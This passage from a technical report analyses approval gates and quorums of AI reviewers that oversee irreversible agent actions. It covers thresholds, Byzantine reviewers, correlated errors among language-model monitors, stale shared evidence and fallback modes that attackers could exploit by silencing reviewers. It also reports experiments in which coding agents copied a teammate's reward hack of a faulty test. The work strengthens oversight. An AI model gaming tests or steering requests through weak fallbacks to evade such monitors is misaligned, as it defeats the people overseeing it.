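An operator can often divide an irreversible action into a reversible stage and an irreversible one, each with its own default. With the quarantine described earlier, the agent first moves the backup files to another volume and erases them later. If moving them back would cost $100, and refusing the move would stop the database for an hour, the gate should allow the move unless the move is more than 99.8% likely to be a mistake. The erasure still risks $200,000, but once the files have been moved, delaying it costs only the storage. If a day's storage costs $5, the gate should refuse the erasure when the chance of harm is above one in 40,000.

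During an intrusion, the gate could block the server's outgoing traffic at once and require five approvals before anyone wipes its disk. If the panel doesn't decide in time, a block that expires automatically lets the intruder resume copying data, while one that stays in place keeps a healthy server offline after a false alarm. The operator has to compare H and D again to decide whether the block should expire.

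Several agent designs already separate the stages. *MemTX* (2026) lets agents use reversible tools freely and checks only irreversible calls. *Cordon* (2026) holds back effects on the outside world until the whole transaction has passed its checks, because once released, they can only be compensated for, not undone. *CoAgent* (2026) saves a database's contents before deleting it and discards the copy once the agent's session is final. The panel's strictest rule belongs at the point of discarding the copy, because that step is irreversible.

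Staging fails if a stage that was supposed to be reversible isn't. According to Waghmare and Sufi, exact restoration is possible only if there is a full record of the earlier state, that state can be restored without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Opening a database to the internet for a minute fails the last test, because an administrator can close the connection but can't take back records that a stranger has copied.

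Undoing a change can also destroy later work. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved file erased edits that someone else had made after the agent's. Merging the two versions kept edits to separate paragraphs but left overlapping edits unresolved. The gate should therefore check for later changes before restoring anything. Before the action runs, the gate should also confirm that the saved copy exists. If it cannot, it should apply the default for irreversible actions.

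## How many approvals should be required?

A panel of seven could require more or fewer than five approvals. A higher threshold stops more harmful actions but also blocks more acceptable ones, so the best number depends on how often reviewers err or fail to answer, and on how much harm each kind of error does.

### Three reviewers

Suppose three reviewers judge each request independently, and each is wrong 10% of the time, whether the request is harmful or acceptable. If the gate requires two approvals, a harmful request gets through when at least two reviewers are wrong. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%, and all three with probability 0.1³ = 0.1%, for a total of 2.8%. The gate also blocks 2.8% of acceptable requests, because that too takes at least two mistakes. If the gate requires all three approvals, it lets through only 0.1% of harmful requests, but a single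 mistake is enough to block an acceptable one, so it blocks 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of acceptable requests.

If each reviewer also has a 5% chance of not answering, it approves a harmful request with probability 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5% and an acceptable one with probability 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5%.

| Approvals required | False approval | False refusal | False approval, with silence | False refusal, with silence |
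|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 27.1% | 0.1% | 25.9% | 0.3% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% | 0.09% | 37.5% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.02% | 2.6% | 0.01% | 6.8% |
| 6 of 7 | under 0.001% | 15.0% | under 0.001% | 26.9% |

A silent reviewer can't approve anything by mistake, so silence makes false approvals slightly rarer, but it doubles false refusals under a two-of-three rule. Adding reviewers can reduce both kinds of error at once, as the four-of-seven row shows.

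Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, used the same arithmetic for committees that approve investment projects. If each of N members approves with probability a, the chance of at least q approvals is

Σ C(N, j) aʲ (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ʲ, summed over j from q to N,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of N. Sah and Stiglitz also compare a committee that needs unanimity with a hierarchy, in which a project moves up to the next member only after the last one has approved it. Both accept the same projects, but the hierarchy does less work. With the three reviewers above (and no silence), a harmful request would take 1.11 reviews on average instead of three. An acceptable one would usually have to wait for three reviews in a row, which matters if there is a deadline.

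The operator should write the threshold as a whole number and define what counts as an approval. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) simulated four approval rules with three validators. Its two-thirds rule required all three to approve, because it multiplied three by 0.67 and rounded the result, 2.01, up to three. In the first runs, all four rules behaved identically because the software counted warnings as approvals.

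The table also assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that the size of a jury of language models mattered less than how much its members' errors depended on one another.

### Lenient and strict reviewers

Real reviewers rarely approve bad work and reject good work at the same rate. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had fourteen language models judge feedback on 366 faulty student programs. The models typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of catching invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also the lowest rate of accepting valid feedback, 83.8%.

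A threshold that looks strict can be very weak if the reviewers approve nearly everything. If seven independent reviewers each approved 96% of acceptable requests and 75% of harmful ones, a five-of-seven rule would refuse only 0.2% of the acceptable requests but let 76% of the harmful ones through. Requiring all seven approvals would let through only 13% of the harmful requests but refuse 25% of the acceptable ones. The exact rates will not carry over to a current panel, because the models in this experiment are now old and giving bad feedback on homework is different from deleting a backup.

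*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) reports that high approval thresholds can block many good requests. With twelve monitors, a majority rule of seven approvals let through almost no unsafe requests but rejected 57.1% of the good ones, and unanimity rejected 99.3%. The best simple threshold was five out of twelve, less than a majority, which cut false rejections to 33.2% with 0.1% unsafe approvals. A weighted vote, which gives more reliable voters more influence, had the same rate of unsafe approvals but rejected only 7.4% of the good requests. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) may show a similar problem. A two-of-three signing quorum of Claude models achieved only 0.8% "true-state utilization", which suggests that it hardly ever authorised an action even when the facts supported it.

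An operator therefore has to measure how often its own reviewers approve harmful requests and how often they approve acceptable ones, instead of copying a threshold from another panel.

### What industrial safety systems count

Engineers face the same choice when they decide how many sensors must detect danger before a plant shuts down. They write "2oo3", for two out of three, for a system that shuts the plant down when at least two of its three sensors detect danger. The 2 is the number of signals needed to stop, whereas a review panel's threshold is the number of approvals needed to proceed. When a panel of N reviewers requires q approvals, N − q + 1 reviewers can block an action by withholding theirs, so requiring five approvals out of seven is a 3oo7 system for blocking actions.

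Such a system can fail to shut down in an emergency (a dangerous failure) or shut down for no reason (a spurious trip). Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* that an MooN system tolerates N − M sensors that fail to signal an emergency and M − 1 that raise false alarms. A 1oo3 system still works with two dead sensors, but one false alarm shuts down the plant. A 2oo3 system tolerates one fault of either kind. The 3oo7 panel tolerates four wrong approvals and two missing ones, the same limits as for refusal at the deadline.

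The general safety standard IEC 61508 classes spurious trips as safe failures, but Lundteigen and Rausand point out that they can still be harmful. They interrupt production and stress equipment, restarting a plant is risky, and a spurious trip can inflate an airbag while somebody is driving. The standard for process industries, IEC 61511, therefore requires designers to state the highest allowable spurious trip rate, although Ye (2020) says in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* that safety engineers often ignore this requirement.

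Ye also warns that operators who lose trust in a system may bypass it. A panel needs a stated limit on false refusals for the same reason. If it blocks 27% of a team's routine clean-ups, somebody will be tempted to give the agent an administrator password, which would let it act without any approvals.

Ye's formula for the spurious trip rate of a 2oo3 system is 6(1 − β)²λ²r + βλ, where λ is the rate of false alarms per sensor, r is the time needed to repair one, and β is the share of false alarms that affect all the sensors at once. If each sensor gives one false alarm in ten years, repairs take three days, and β is 10%, a 1oo3 system would stop the plant about once every three years and a 2oo3 system about once every 96 years. Shared causes would account for 96% of the 2oo3 system's stops. Ye's simplified formula leaves out coinciding independent false alarms when a system requires two votes,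 because they are so rare.

### Three conditions on the threshold

He and Yu derive three conditions for a panel of AI reviewers in which up to f are Byzantine. Among the others, at most e mistakenly approve any given harmful request, and at most u fail to provide a usable approval for an acceptable one because they reject it, abstain, time out or return something unreadable. A certificate is a set of q signed approvals for the same request.

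- **Blocking harmful actions.** A harmful request can collect at most f + e approvals. The threshold has to be higher than that, so q ≥ f + e + 1.
- **Preventing conflicting certificates.** Any two groups of q reviewers out of N share at least 2q − N members. Only the f Byzantine reviewers would sign both certificates, so the overlap must be larger than f. This gives 2q ≥ N + f + 1.
- **Liveness.** If the Byzantine reviewers withhold their votes, an acceptable request can still count on N − f − u approvals. The threshold can't be higher than that, so q ≤ N − f − u.

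The condition on conflicting certificates doesn't include mistaken reviewers, because a reviewer that follows the protocol signs only one of two conflicting requests, even if it picks the wrong one.

Suppose a panel has seven reviewers, with f = 1 and e = 2. To block harmful actions, q must be at least 4. To prevent conflicting certificates, 2q must be at least 9, so q must be at least 5. If u = 1, liveness requires q to be at most 5, so q = 5 is the only threshold that meets all three conditions. If u = 2, liveness requires q to be at most 4, so no threshold meets all three.

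When u = 2, q = 4 is enough as long as a single trusted gate handles every request in turn. Two groups of four may have only one member in common, and that member may be Byzantine. Three well-behaved reviewers and the Byzantine one could then approve deleting snapshot A while the other three and the same Byzantine one approve deleting snapshot B, and both certificates would be valid. With a single gate, the state counter voids the second certificate as soon as the first deletion runs.

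Classical Byzantine fault tolerance is the special case in which reviewers who follow the protocol are always right and always answer, so e = u = 0. Combining the conditions on liveness and conflicting certificates then gives N ≥ 3f + 1, the familiar bound. With exactly 3f + 1 reviewers, the only possible threshold is 2f + 1. For f = 2, that is five out of seven. The same rule can therefore rest on quite different assumptions about the reviewers:

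| Byzantine reviewers (f) | Mistaken approvals tolerated (e) | Unusable votes tolerated (u) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

In general, a suitable threshold exists only if N is at least 2f + e + u + 1 and at least 3f + 2u + 1. With f = 1, e = 2 and u = 1, both bounds equal six, so six reviewers with a threshold of four would be enough. The seventh reviewer lets the panel tolerate one more mistaken approval. An operator who cautiously counted every mistaken reviewer as Byzantine would apply the classical bound to three faults and need ten reviewers.

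### Where e and u come from

He and Yu define the bounds e and u statistically, because nobody can look inside a language model and prove that at most two of seven reviewers will misread a request. The bound e is the smallest number for which the probability that more than e reviewers mistakenly approve a harmful request is no higher than a chosen limit, such as 5%. The bound u is defined the same way for unusable votes on acceptable requests.

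The reviewers from the first example show how demanding this is. Suppose one of the seven is Byzantine and the other six are independent, each with a 10% error rate and a 5% silence rate. More than one of the six mistakenly approves a harmful request 10.5% of the time, but more than two do so only 1.4% of the time, so e = 2. More than one of the six fails to provide a usable approval for an acceptable request 21% of the time, and more than two fail 4.3% of the time, so u = 2. With these values, no threshold meets all three conditions. Reducing u to 1 would require lowering each reviewer's failure rate on acceptable requests from 14.5% to about 6% or less.

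A harmful request is guaranteed to fall short of the threshold only if at most e reviewers err. With a 5% limit, one harmful request in twenty could still get through. Only the rule against conflicting certificates holds regardless of how well the reviewers judge, though it still assumes that at most f of them are Byzantine.

A stricter limit needs much more data. To estimate e, the operator gives the panel requests known to be harmful and counts the mistaken approvals for each. If no more than two reviewers err on any of 500 such requests, the operator can be 95% confident that more than two would err on fewer than 0.6% of harmful requests. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 test requests on which no more than two reviewers err, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million. He and Yu write that a few hundred examples cannot support a claim of one in a million.

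Even a large test covers only requests like those in it. An attacker who knows what the operator tested can submit something unusual, and a provider can update a model overnight. He and Yu suggest that the estimates should typically expire after 30 days, and immediately if a reviewer's model version changes. They also want the test set to include poisoned evidence and hidden instructions, since average performance on routine requests is weak evidence of how reviewers would handle an attack.

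Their comparison of two panels uses invented data. A mixed panel has e = 2 and u = 1, which allows the threshold of five. A panel of seven copies of one model has e = 5 and u = 2. With f = 1, this panel must require all seven approvals to block harmful actions, but it can require at most four to preserve liveness. Even a single trusted gate can't fix this. Adding more copies can't either if e and u grow in proportion to the panel, because N would have to exceed 2f + e + u, and e + u already equals N.

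### Vetoes

A veto lets a single reviewer block an action. Requiring unanimity gives every reviewer a veto, but an operator can also give one only to certain specialists. In He and Yu's prototype, a specialist's rejection blocks the action if the system rates the specialist's confidence as high enough. When He and Yu tested the prototype without this rule, unsafe approvals rose from 0.3% to 3.7%, or from about 2 to about 22 of 600 trials. False rejections fell from 3.1% to 2.6%, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance. If one request in ten is harmful, the veto is the better choice on these figures whenever a false approval is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a false rejection.

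A veto is worth having when a specialist notices something the other reviewers tend to miss together. If the word "active" misleads six general reviewers, they will approve the deletion every time, and only a specialist in backups who checks the restore points and has a veto can stop it. A veto helps much less if it only makes the vote count stricter. Suppose seven independent reviewers each make errors 10% of the time, every reviewer responds, and five approvals are required. Giving one of them a veto reduces false approvals only from 0.018% to 0.013%, but raises false refusals from 2.6% to 11.4%, because that reviewer's mistakes alone can now block acceptable requests.

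If one objection can block an action, a single Byzantine veto holder could stop every acceptable request. Requiring more than one rejection limits this risk. For the fourteen judges described above, Jain and colleagues found that the best rule was to reject feedback if at least four judges called it invalid. After they repaired most of the missing votes, this rule caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a simple majority, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. It still missed most of the invalid feedback because no way of counting votes can catch a problem that too few judges noticed.

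When all fourteen judges answer, "four rejections block" is the same rule as "eleven approvals required". When votes are missing, the first rule counts them as approvals and the second as rejections, like approving or refusing by default at the deadline. At first, 9.7% of the verdicts in this experiment were missing or unusable, which hardly affected the rule based on rejections. This helped because over 90% of the feedback was valid and the missing verdicts came mostly from badly formatted answers. On an oversight panel, however, votes may be missing because of an attacker.

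### Thresholds that depend on the stakes

Holding every request to the same standard would be wasteful. In He and Yu's prototype, the consequence score sets both the approval required and the size of the panel, which has two reviewers for low-risk requests, four for medium-risk and seven for high-risk. A high-risk review uses about ten times as much text as a low-risk one (82,700 tokens against 8,100) and takes nearly three times as long. The score depends on the worst risk factor rather than the average, so an irreversible deletion counts as high-risk even if it affects only one directory.

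This score leaves out the loss from waiting. Sah and Stiglitz's analysis includes both kinds of loss. Let H again be the harm from a false approval, D the loss from a false refusal, and p the share of such requests that are harmful. If each reviewer errs 10% of the time, a reviewer is nine times as likely to approve an acceptable request as a harmful one, and nine times as likely to reject a harmful request as an acceptable one. If k of seven reviewers approve and the rest reject, the votes therefore multiply the odds that the request is acceptable by 9ᵏ / 9⁷⁻ᵏ = 9²ᵏ⁻⁷. The gate should approve if this number is at least pH / ((1 − p)D).

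Four approvals multiply the odds by 9, five by 729 and six by 59,049. The table applies these multipliers to three of the invented cases used earlier to choose a default, assuming one request in ten is harmful. In the server case, "harmful" means the alarm is false.

| Request | H | D | Evidence needed | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete backups; disk has room until morning | $200,000 | $20 | 1,111 | 6 of 7 |
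| Delete backups; refusal stops the database for an hour | $200,000 | $50,000 | 0.44 | 4 of 7 |
| Disconnect server; refusal gives an intruder ten minutes | $10,000 | $50,000 | 0.02 | 3 of 7 |

The same deletion needs six approvals when delay does little harm and four when delay does serious harm. A threshold of three can't prevent conflicting certificates, so it is suitable only with a single trusted gate. With one Byzantine reviewer, it also tolerates only one mistaken approval.

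These thresholds depend heavily on how good the reviewers are. If they approve 96% of acceptable requests and 75% of harmful ones, an approval multiplies the odds by only 1.28. Even seven approvals multiply them by 5.6, not the 1,111 needed in the first row. The gate should refuse that deletion however the panel votes, unless it has other evidence, such as a successful test restore. The case in the second row would need six approvals instead of four.

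Counting only approvals also ignores the difference between a rejection and a missing vote. If votes are missing for reasons unrelated to the request, four approvals, one rejection and two missing votes multiply the odds by 9³ = 729, as do five approvals and two rejections. Yet a threshold of five approvals refuses the first request and accepts the second. Lowering the threshold when votes are missing would remove this inconsistency, but it would also give an attacker a reason to silence reviewers.

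Sah and Stiglitz found that the best approval threshold rises with committee size, but by less than the number of members added. When the two error rates are equal, every two extra members raise it by about one. With 10% errors, for example, only the margin between approvals and rejections matters, so a vote of 13 to 8 in a panel of 21 is as strong as a vote of 6 to 1 in a panel of 7. This holds only if the errors are independent.

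## Do several reviewers amount to several independent checks?

If seven reviewers each wrongly approve 10% of harmful requests and err independently, at least five of them wrongly approve the same request about once in every 5,700 harmful requests. If they all err on the same requests, all seven wrongly approve one harmful request in ten, and the panel is no safer than a single reviewer. In recent measurements, panels of language models were close to the second case.

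### Why agreement cannot certify an action

As He and Yu proved in the argument described earlier, a gate that receives only the evidence file and the votes cannot distinguish a safe deletion from a disastrous one when the file and votes are the same for both. Reweighting the votes doesn't help, because the new rule would still receive the same input in both cases. The result applies to every such rule that ever approves anything, as long as nothing limits how the reviewers err.

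Votes are still evidence if reviewers approve acceptable requests more often than harmful ones. If each reviewer errs independently 10% of the time, as assumed earlier, seven approvals multiply the odds that a request is acceptable by about 4.8 million. But if all seven always reach the same verdict, the first approval multiplies the odds by nine and the other six don't change them.

He and Yu also prove a lower bound on the risk. Suppose that on 1% of harmful requests, a misleading word such as "active" makes every copy of one model approve. If there are enough copies to meet the threshold, the panel approves at least 1% of harmful requests. Using fifty copies instead of five doesn't lower this minimum, even if the gate requires all fifty to approve, because extra copies only average out the errors they make separately. The bound stops applying when the copies can't meet the threshold alone.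 If only four of the seven reviewers are copies and the gate requires five approvals, a harmful request passes only if a different kind of reviewer also errs.

The rate at which each pair of reviewers errs together does not determine how often all of them do. Suppose three reviewers each wrongly approve 10% of harmful requests, and each pair errs together on 1%, as independence predicts. All three may never err together, or they may all err on the same 1%. A gate that requires all three approvals can therefore wrongly approve anywhere from none of the harmful requests to 1% of them, which is ten times the 0.1% expected from full independence.

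### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program in the hope that they will not make the same mistakes. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) recount that Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 and found that independently developed versions can still fail together. He and Yu attribute these joint failures to shared specifications and difficult inputs.

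Difficult inputs alone can make reviewers' errors correlated. Suppose one request in ten is misleading, and each reviewer gets it wrong 70% of the time but gets the other nine wrong only one time in thirty. Each reviewer errs 10% of the time overall, and the reviewers share no model, data or messages. But their errors have a correlation of 0.44, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always err together. The table compares this panel with one whose errors are independent.

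| Approvals required | False approval, independent | False approval, correlated | False refusal, independent | False refusal, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 0.3% | 8.7% | 0.3% | 8.7% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.02% | 6.5% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| 6 of 7 | under 0.001% | 3.3% | 15.0% | 11.8% |
| 7 of 7 | under 0.001% | 0.8% | 52.2% | 29.0% |

With five approvals required, the correlated panel is only slightly better than one reviewer, who would get 10% of each kind of request wrong. Approval by all seven reviewers multiplies the odds by 86, compared with 4.8 million if the reviewers were independent. In the earlier example with invented numbers, deleting the backups while the disk had room until morning required a multiplier of 1,111, so even unanimous approval would not justify it. A vote of five to two in favor would count slightly against the request, because in this model split votes come mostly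 from the misleading requests.

### How often do language models err together?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. In a second collection of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

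Reviewers bought from different vendors may not even be different models. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend in 130 models. After they adjusted for the overlap that accuracy alone would produce, more capable models from different developers made more similar mistakes. They also asked nine models to mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even when accuracy was held constant. This suggests that reviewers should differ from the proposer as well as from one another, because a reviewer that resembles the proposer may be more likely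 to accept its errors.

For an approve-or-reject verdict, two wrong reviewers necessarily agree, so what matters is how often they are wrong about the same request. If the average correlation between the errors of N reviewers is ρ, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent votes as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

The average of N correlated verdicts varies as much as the average of this smaller number of independent ones. The smaller number stays below 1/ρ however many reviewers the operator adds.

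*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, which judged whether one statement follows from another. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All of them were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, though fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected under independence. The majority vote scored 72.0% and the best single model 71.8%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

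The correct answers in that experiment were the majority views of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But the panel was worth only 2.0 votes on RewardBench, a test in which judges pick the better of two responses.

Newer models share their errors too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were each 91–93% accurate on RewardBench. The models made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. On a safety dataset, their average accuracy fell to 71%, and majority voting did slightly worse, at 68%.

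*SynthAVE* (2026) measured 21 judge configurations used to check product data. The table also gives RewardBench results for two mixed panels from Hossain and colleagues.

| Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier models | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| The same six plus five small open-weight models | 0.19 | 3.8 |
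| 21 configurations in *SynthAVE* | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The six frontier models have the same correlation as the invented panel of seven. Adding the open-weight models doubled the equivalent number of votes because the two groups shared few errors, but it raised the majority's accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%, below the three-model panel's 93.3%. Extra independence does little for accuracy if the added reviewers are often wrong. Hossain and colleagues warn that the equivalent number of votes measures lost information and does not predict a majority's accuracy.

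Evidence on whether mixing model families helps is inconsistent. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Hossain and colleagues found a similar difference on one dataset but a small one in the opposite direction on RewardBench.

For a gate, the worst case is an error that every reviewer makes. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 frontier models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions. A statistical model fitted to the average correlation between pairs of models predicted far fewer such cases, even when only one model per provider was included. An operator who measures only the correlation between pairs of reviewers could therefore badly underestimate this risk.

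At least one reviewer may still be right when the majority is wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, while the majority was right on 84.3% and the best single model on 90.5%. But counting votes can't identify which model is right.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up errors from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, and told them not to tailor their code to the tests. Agents that obeyed could submit a correct program that failed that test or report that the test was wrong, while those that cheated made it pass.

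When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and 4% among those that saw only honest work. Most agents copied the cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat, 59 also cheated.

Most of these experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and behavior varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. All the tasks were programming problems, and the agents that copied were doing the work rather than reviewing it, so it is only an inference that reviewers would copy bad approvals in the same way. The risk is still a good reason not to show reviewers earlier verdicts on similar requests before they vote.

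The results apply more directly to proposers. If the gate refuses a harmful deletion but the request stays in a log that other agents read, those agents may submit similar requests, and each one gives the panel another chance to make a mistake. Vaid did not test whether removing a rejected cheat from the record would stop the copying. Warnings from honest agents helped mainly before the cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label and 82% copied one marked as accepted.

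### A test of a deliberately diverse panel

The prototype by He and Yu selects reviewers for their differences, which is meant to prevent shared errors. It has four models and six specialist roles, including security auditor, database administrator and backup reviewer. The system estimates from past cases how strongly the errors of each pair of reviewers are correlated, and it limits this correlation more strictly for riskier requests. Each reviewer works in isolation, with read-only data and no direct network access.

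He and Yu tested the prototype on 500 synthetic scenarios about servers, databases and access rights. They labelled 310 as safe, 150 as unsafe and 40 as ambiguous. They used 100 scenarios to calibrate the system, then ran each of the remaining 370 clear scenarios five times.

| Who decides | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One model | 18.5% | 8.7% |
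| Panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Diverse panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The diverse panel did far better on both counts than one model or a panel of copies. But the comparison exaggerates the effect of diversity. The "one model" was the proposer checking its own request, and all the copies ran on a compact model, while the diverse panel could also use two frontier models, so some of the improvement may come from better reviewers.

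He and Yu also removed one feature at a time. Without specialist roles, unsafe approvals rose to 14.8% and rejections of safe requests to 15.1%, so telling reviewers what to look for mattered a great deal. Without confidence weighting, the figures were 2.1% and 5.8%. A version labelled "no diversity" approved 6.9% of unsafe requests. Oddly, this did less damage than removing the roles alone. Perhaps He and Yu switched off only the rule that enforces diversity, which would have left the panel partly mixed.

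They then simulated stronger correlation by resampling the reviewers' results. Unsafe approvals by the diverse panel rose from 0.1% with no correlation to 0.8% at a correlation of 0.5 and 8.4% at full correlation. The panel of copies reached 21.0% at full correlation, the same as its measured rate, which suggests that the copies were in effect acting as one reviewer. The 0.8% figure may be too low for a real panel with a correlation of 0.5, because the simulation built its joint errors from pairwise correlations, much like the statistical model that underestimated how often all 15 frontier models were wrong.

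He and Yu built the system, wrote the scenarios and checked the labels themselves, so an independent test could give quite different results. They did not test human reviewers, and the human delays they use for comparison are assumptions.

### Count the sources of evidence

Different models can still make the same mistake if they read the same bad data. Suppose a panel of five must check that snapshot B works before snapshot A is deleted, and deletion needs three approvals. Three reviewers approve because a backup log records a successful test of B on Monday. The disk holding B failed on Tuesday, but the log has not been updated. The other two vote against deletion, one after reading the disk's error counter and the other after trying to restore a file from B. Three approvals are enough, so the gate deletes A, the last good snapshot.

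He and Yu use the term "epistemic fault domain" for the group of reviewers that a single fault can reach. Their "structural epistemic cut" is the smallest number of faults that together reach enough reviewers to approve a request, and for this panel it is one.

| Change to the panel | Bad sources needed for approval |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Add two reviewers with their own sources, still requiring three approvals | 1 |
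| Require four approvals from the original five reviewers | 2 |
| Give each of the five reviewers a separate source, requiring three approvals | 3 |

He and Yu prove that adding reviewers at a fixed threshold never raises this number. The three who read the stale log can still approve the deletion, however many colleagues vote against it. To raise the number, the operator has to change the threshold or the sources.

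A stale source can also block a good request, for example if it lists a fault that engineers have since repaired. On a panel of seven that needs five approvals, a source shared by three reviewers can cause a false refusal, and one shared by five can cause a false approval. If the other reviewers are right and respond in time, limiting each source to two reviewers prevents both errors.

The number of independent checks an operator counts depends on which faults the operator has considered. Two monitoring services look like separate sources until someone discovers that both read the same database. Such a discovery can lower the count but never raise it. If the operator also counts a flaw in the model as a fault, seven copies of one model have a cut of one, even if each reads different data, because one flaw can affect them all.

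He and Yu propose that, after the vote, the gate should check what each reviewer read, treat unknown sources as shared, and refuse the action if too few separate faults could have produced the approval. This requires reliable records, because a reviewer that hides a shared source would make the panel look safer than it is. Even when an approval would have required many separate faults, the reviewers could still have made the same mistake by coincidence.

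The evidence for this approach so far comes from theory and simulation. In one simulation, a panel of three reviewers needed two approvals, and one source was faulty. Different models that all read the faulty source approved 96.8% of unsafe requests, while copies of one model with separate sources approved 6.7%. This difference follows largely from the simulation's assumptions, because the researchers set the probability that a bad source would mislead a reviewer and left out errors that all copies of a model share. They also specified a benchmark of 120 tasks for real models but reported no results from it.

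### Does diversity produce more split votes?

In that simulation, giving copies of one model separate sources raised disagreement among them from 26% of cases to 91%. The disagreement was useful because one reviewer had false data and the others did not. But on acceptable requests, disagreement can lead to refusal.

Diversity among reviewers reduces liveness when approval must be nearly unanimous, but can improve it when the threshold allows a few dissenters. In the calculation with seven reviewers and a 10% error rate, independent reviewers unanimously approve only 48% of acceptable requests, while correlated reviewers unanimously approve 71%. The correlated panel therefore refuses fewer acceptable requests when seven approvals are required, and it also refuses fewer when six are required. With five required, the independent panel refuses 2.6% and the correlated panel 9.8%, because independent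 errors usually remove only one or two approvals, which leaves at least five.

He and Yu's experiment fits this pattern. Their diverse panel rejected 3.1% of safe requests, while the panel of copies rejected 6.8%, although the difference in model quality may explain part of the gap.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, between diverse groups of models and equally capable groups selected without regard to diversity. With majority voting, the diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks and more correct answers on nine. On the tenth, a set of very hard questions called Humanity's Last Exam, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but also 1.2 fewer correct ones, and left 5.5 more questions without a majority answer. That would usually be a good trade when reviewing an irreversible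 deletion, but it might not be when reviewing a request to disconnect a server during an attack.

Rules that enforce diversity can also block a request before anyone votes. If He and Yu's prototype cannot find enough reviewers whose errors are sufficiently uncorrelated, it rejects the request or escalates it. The average correlation of 0.44 among six frontier models suggests that a strict limit on correlation could leave very few eligible panels. The check on sources can also delay a decision after the vote, because a panel that fails it must replace reviewers, change its threshold or find new evidence, and then vote again.

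## What can a panel fall back to, and what does each step give up?

If a panel is still short of approvals at its deadline, the gate can switch to a fallback mode instead of refusing. A fallback mode is a different procedure for reaching a decision, such as asking again or accepting fewer approvals. Each fallback makes a decision more likely but replaces one of the panel's guarantees with a new assumption.

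How much this matters depends on how many harmful requests reach the fallback. Suppose the normal procedure approves a share *a* of harmful requests, a share *t* go on to the fallback, and the fallback approves a share *b* of those. The panel then approves a total share of *a* + *tb*. Even if the fallback is meant for emergencies, *t* can be close to 1. A harmful request is supposed to fall short of five approvals, and with seven independent reviewers who are each wrong 10% of the time, 99.98% of harmful requests do. If falling short is enough to trigger the fallback, nearly every harmful request is decided again under the fallback's rule.

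The gate can reduce t by making a refusal final after three rejections, since five approvals are then impossible, and by using the fallback only when votes are missing. This helps with accidental outages, but an attacker who can silence reviewers can still send a request to the fallback. If the fallback is easier to satisfy than the normal procedure, the panel is therefore only as safe as the fallback.

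The table compares six fallbacks for a panel that normally requires five approvals out of seven. The third column covers the case where one reviewer is Byzantine.

| Fallback | Fewest wrong approvals that let a harmful action run | Can two copies of the gate approve conflicting actions? | New assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the silent reviewers again | 5 | No | They answer by the new deadline |
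| Replace the silent reviewers | 5 | Yes, unless the copies agree on the new list | The substitutes are as accurate and independent |
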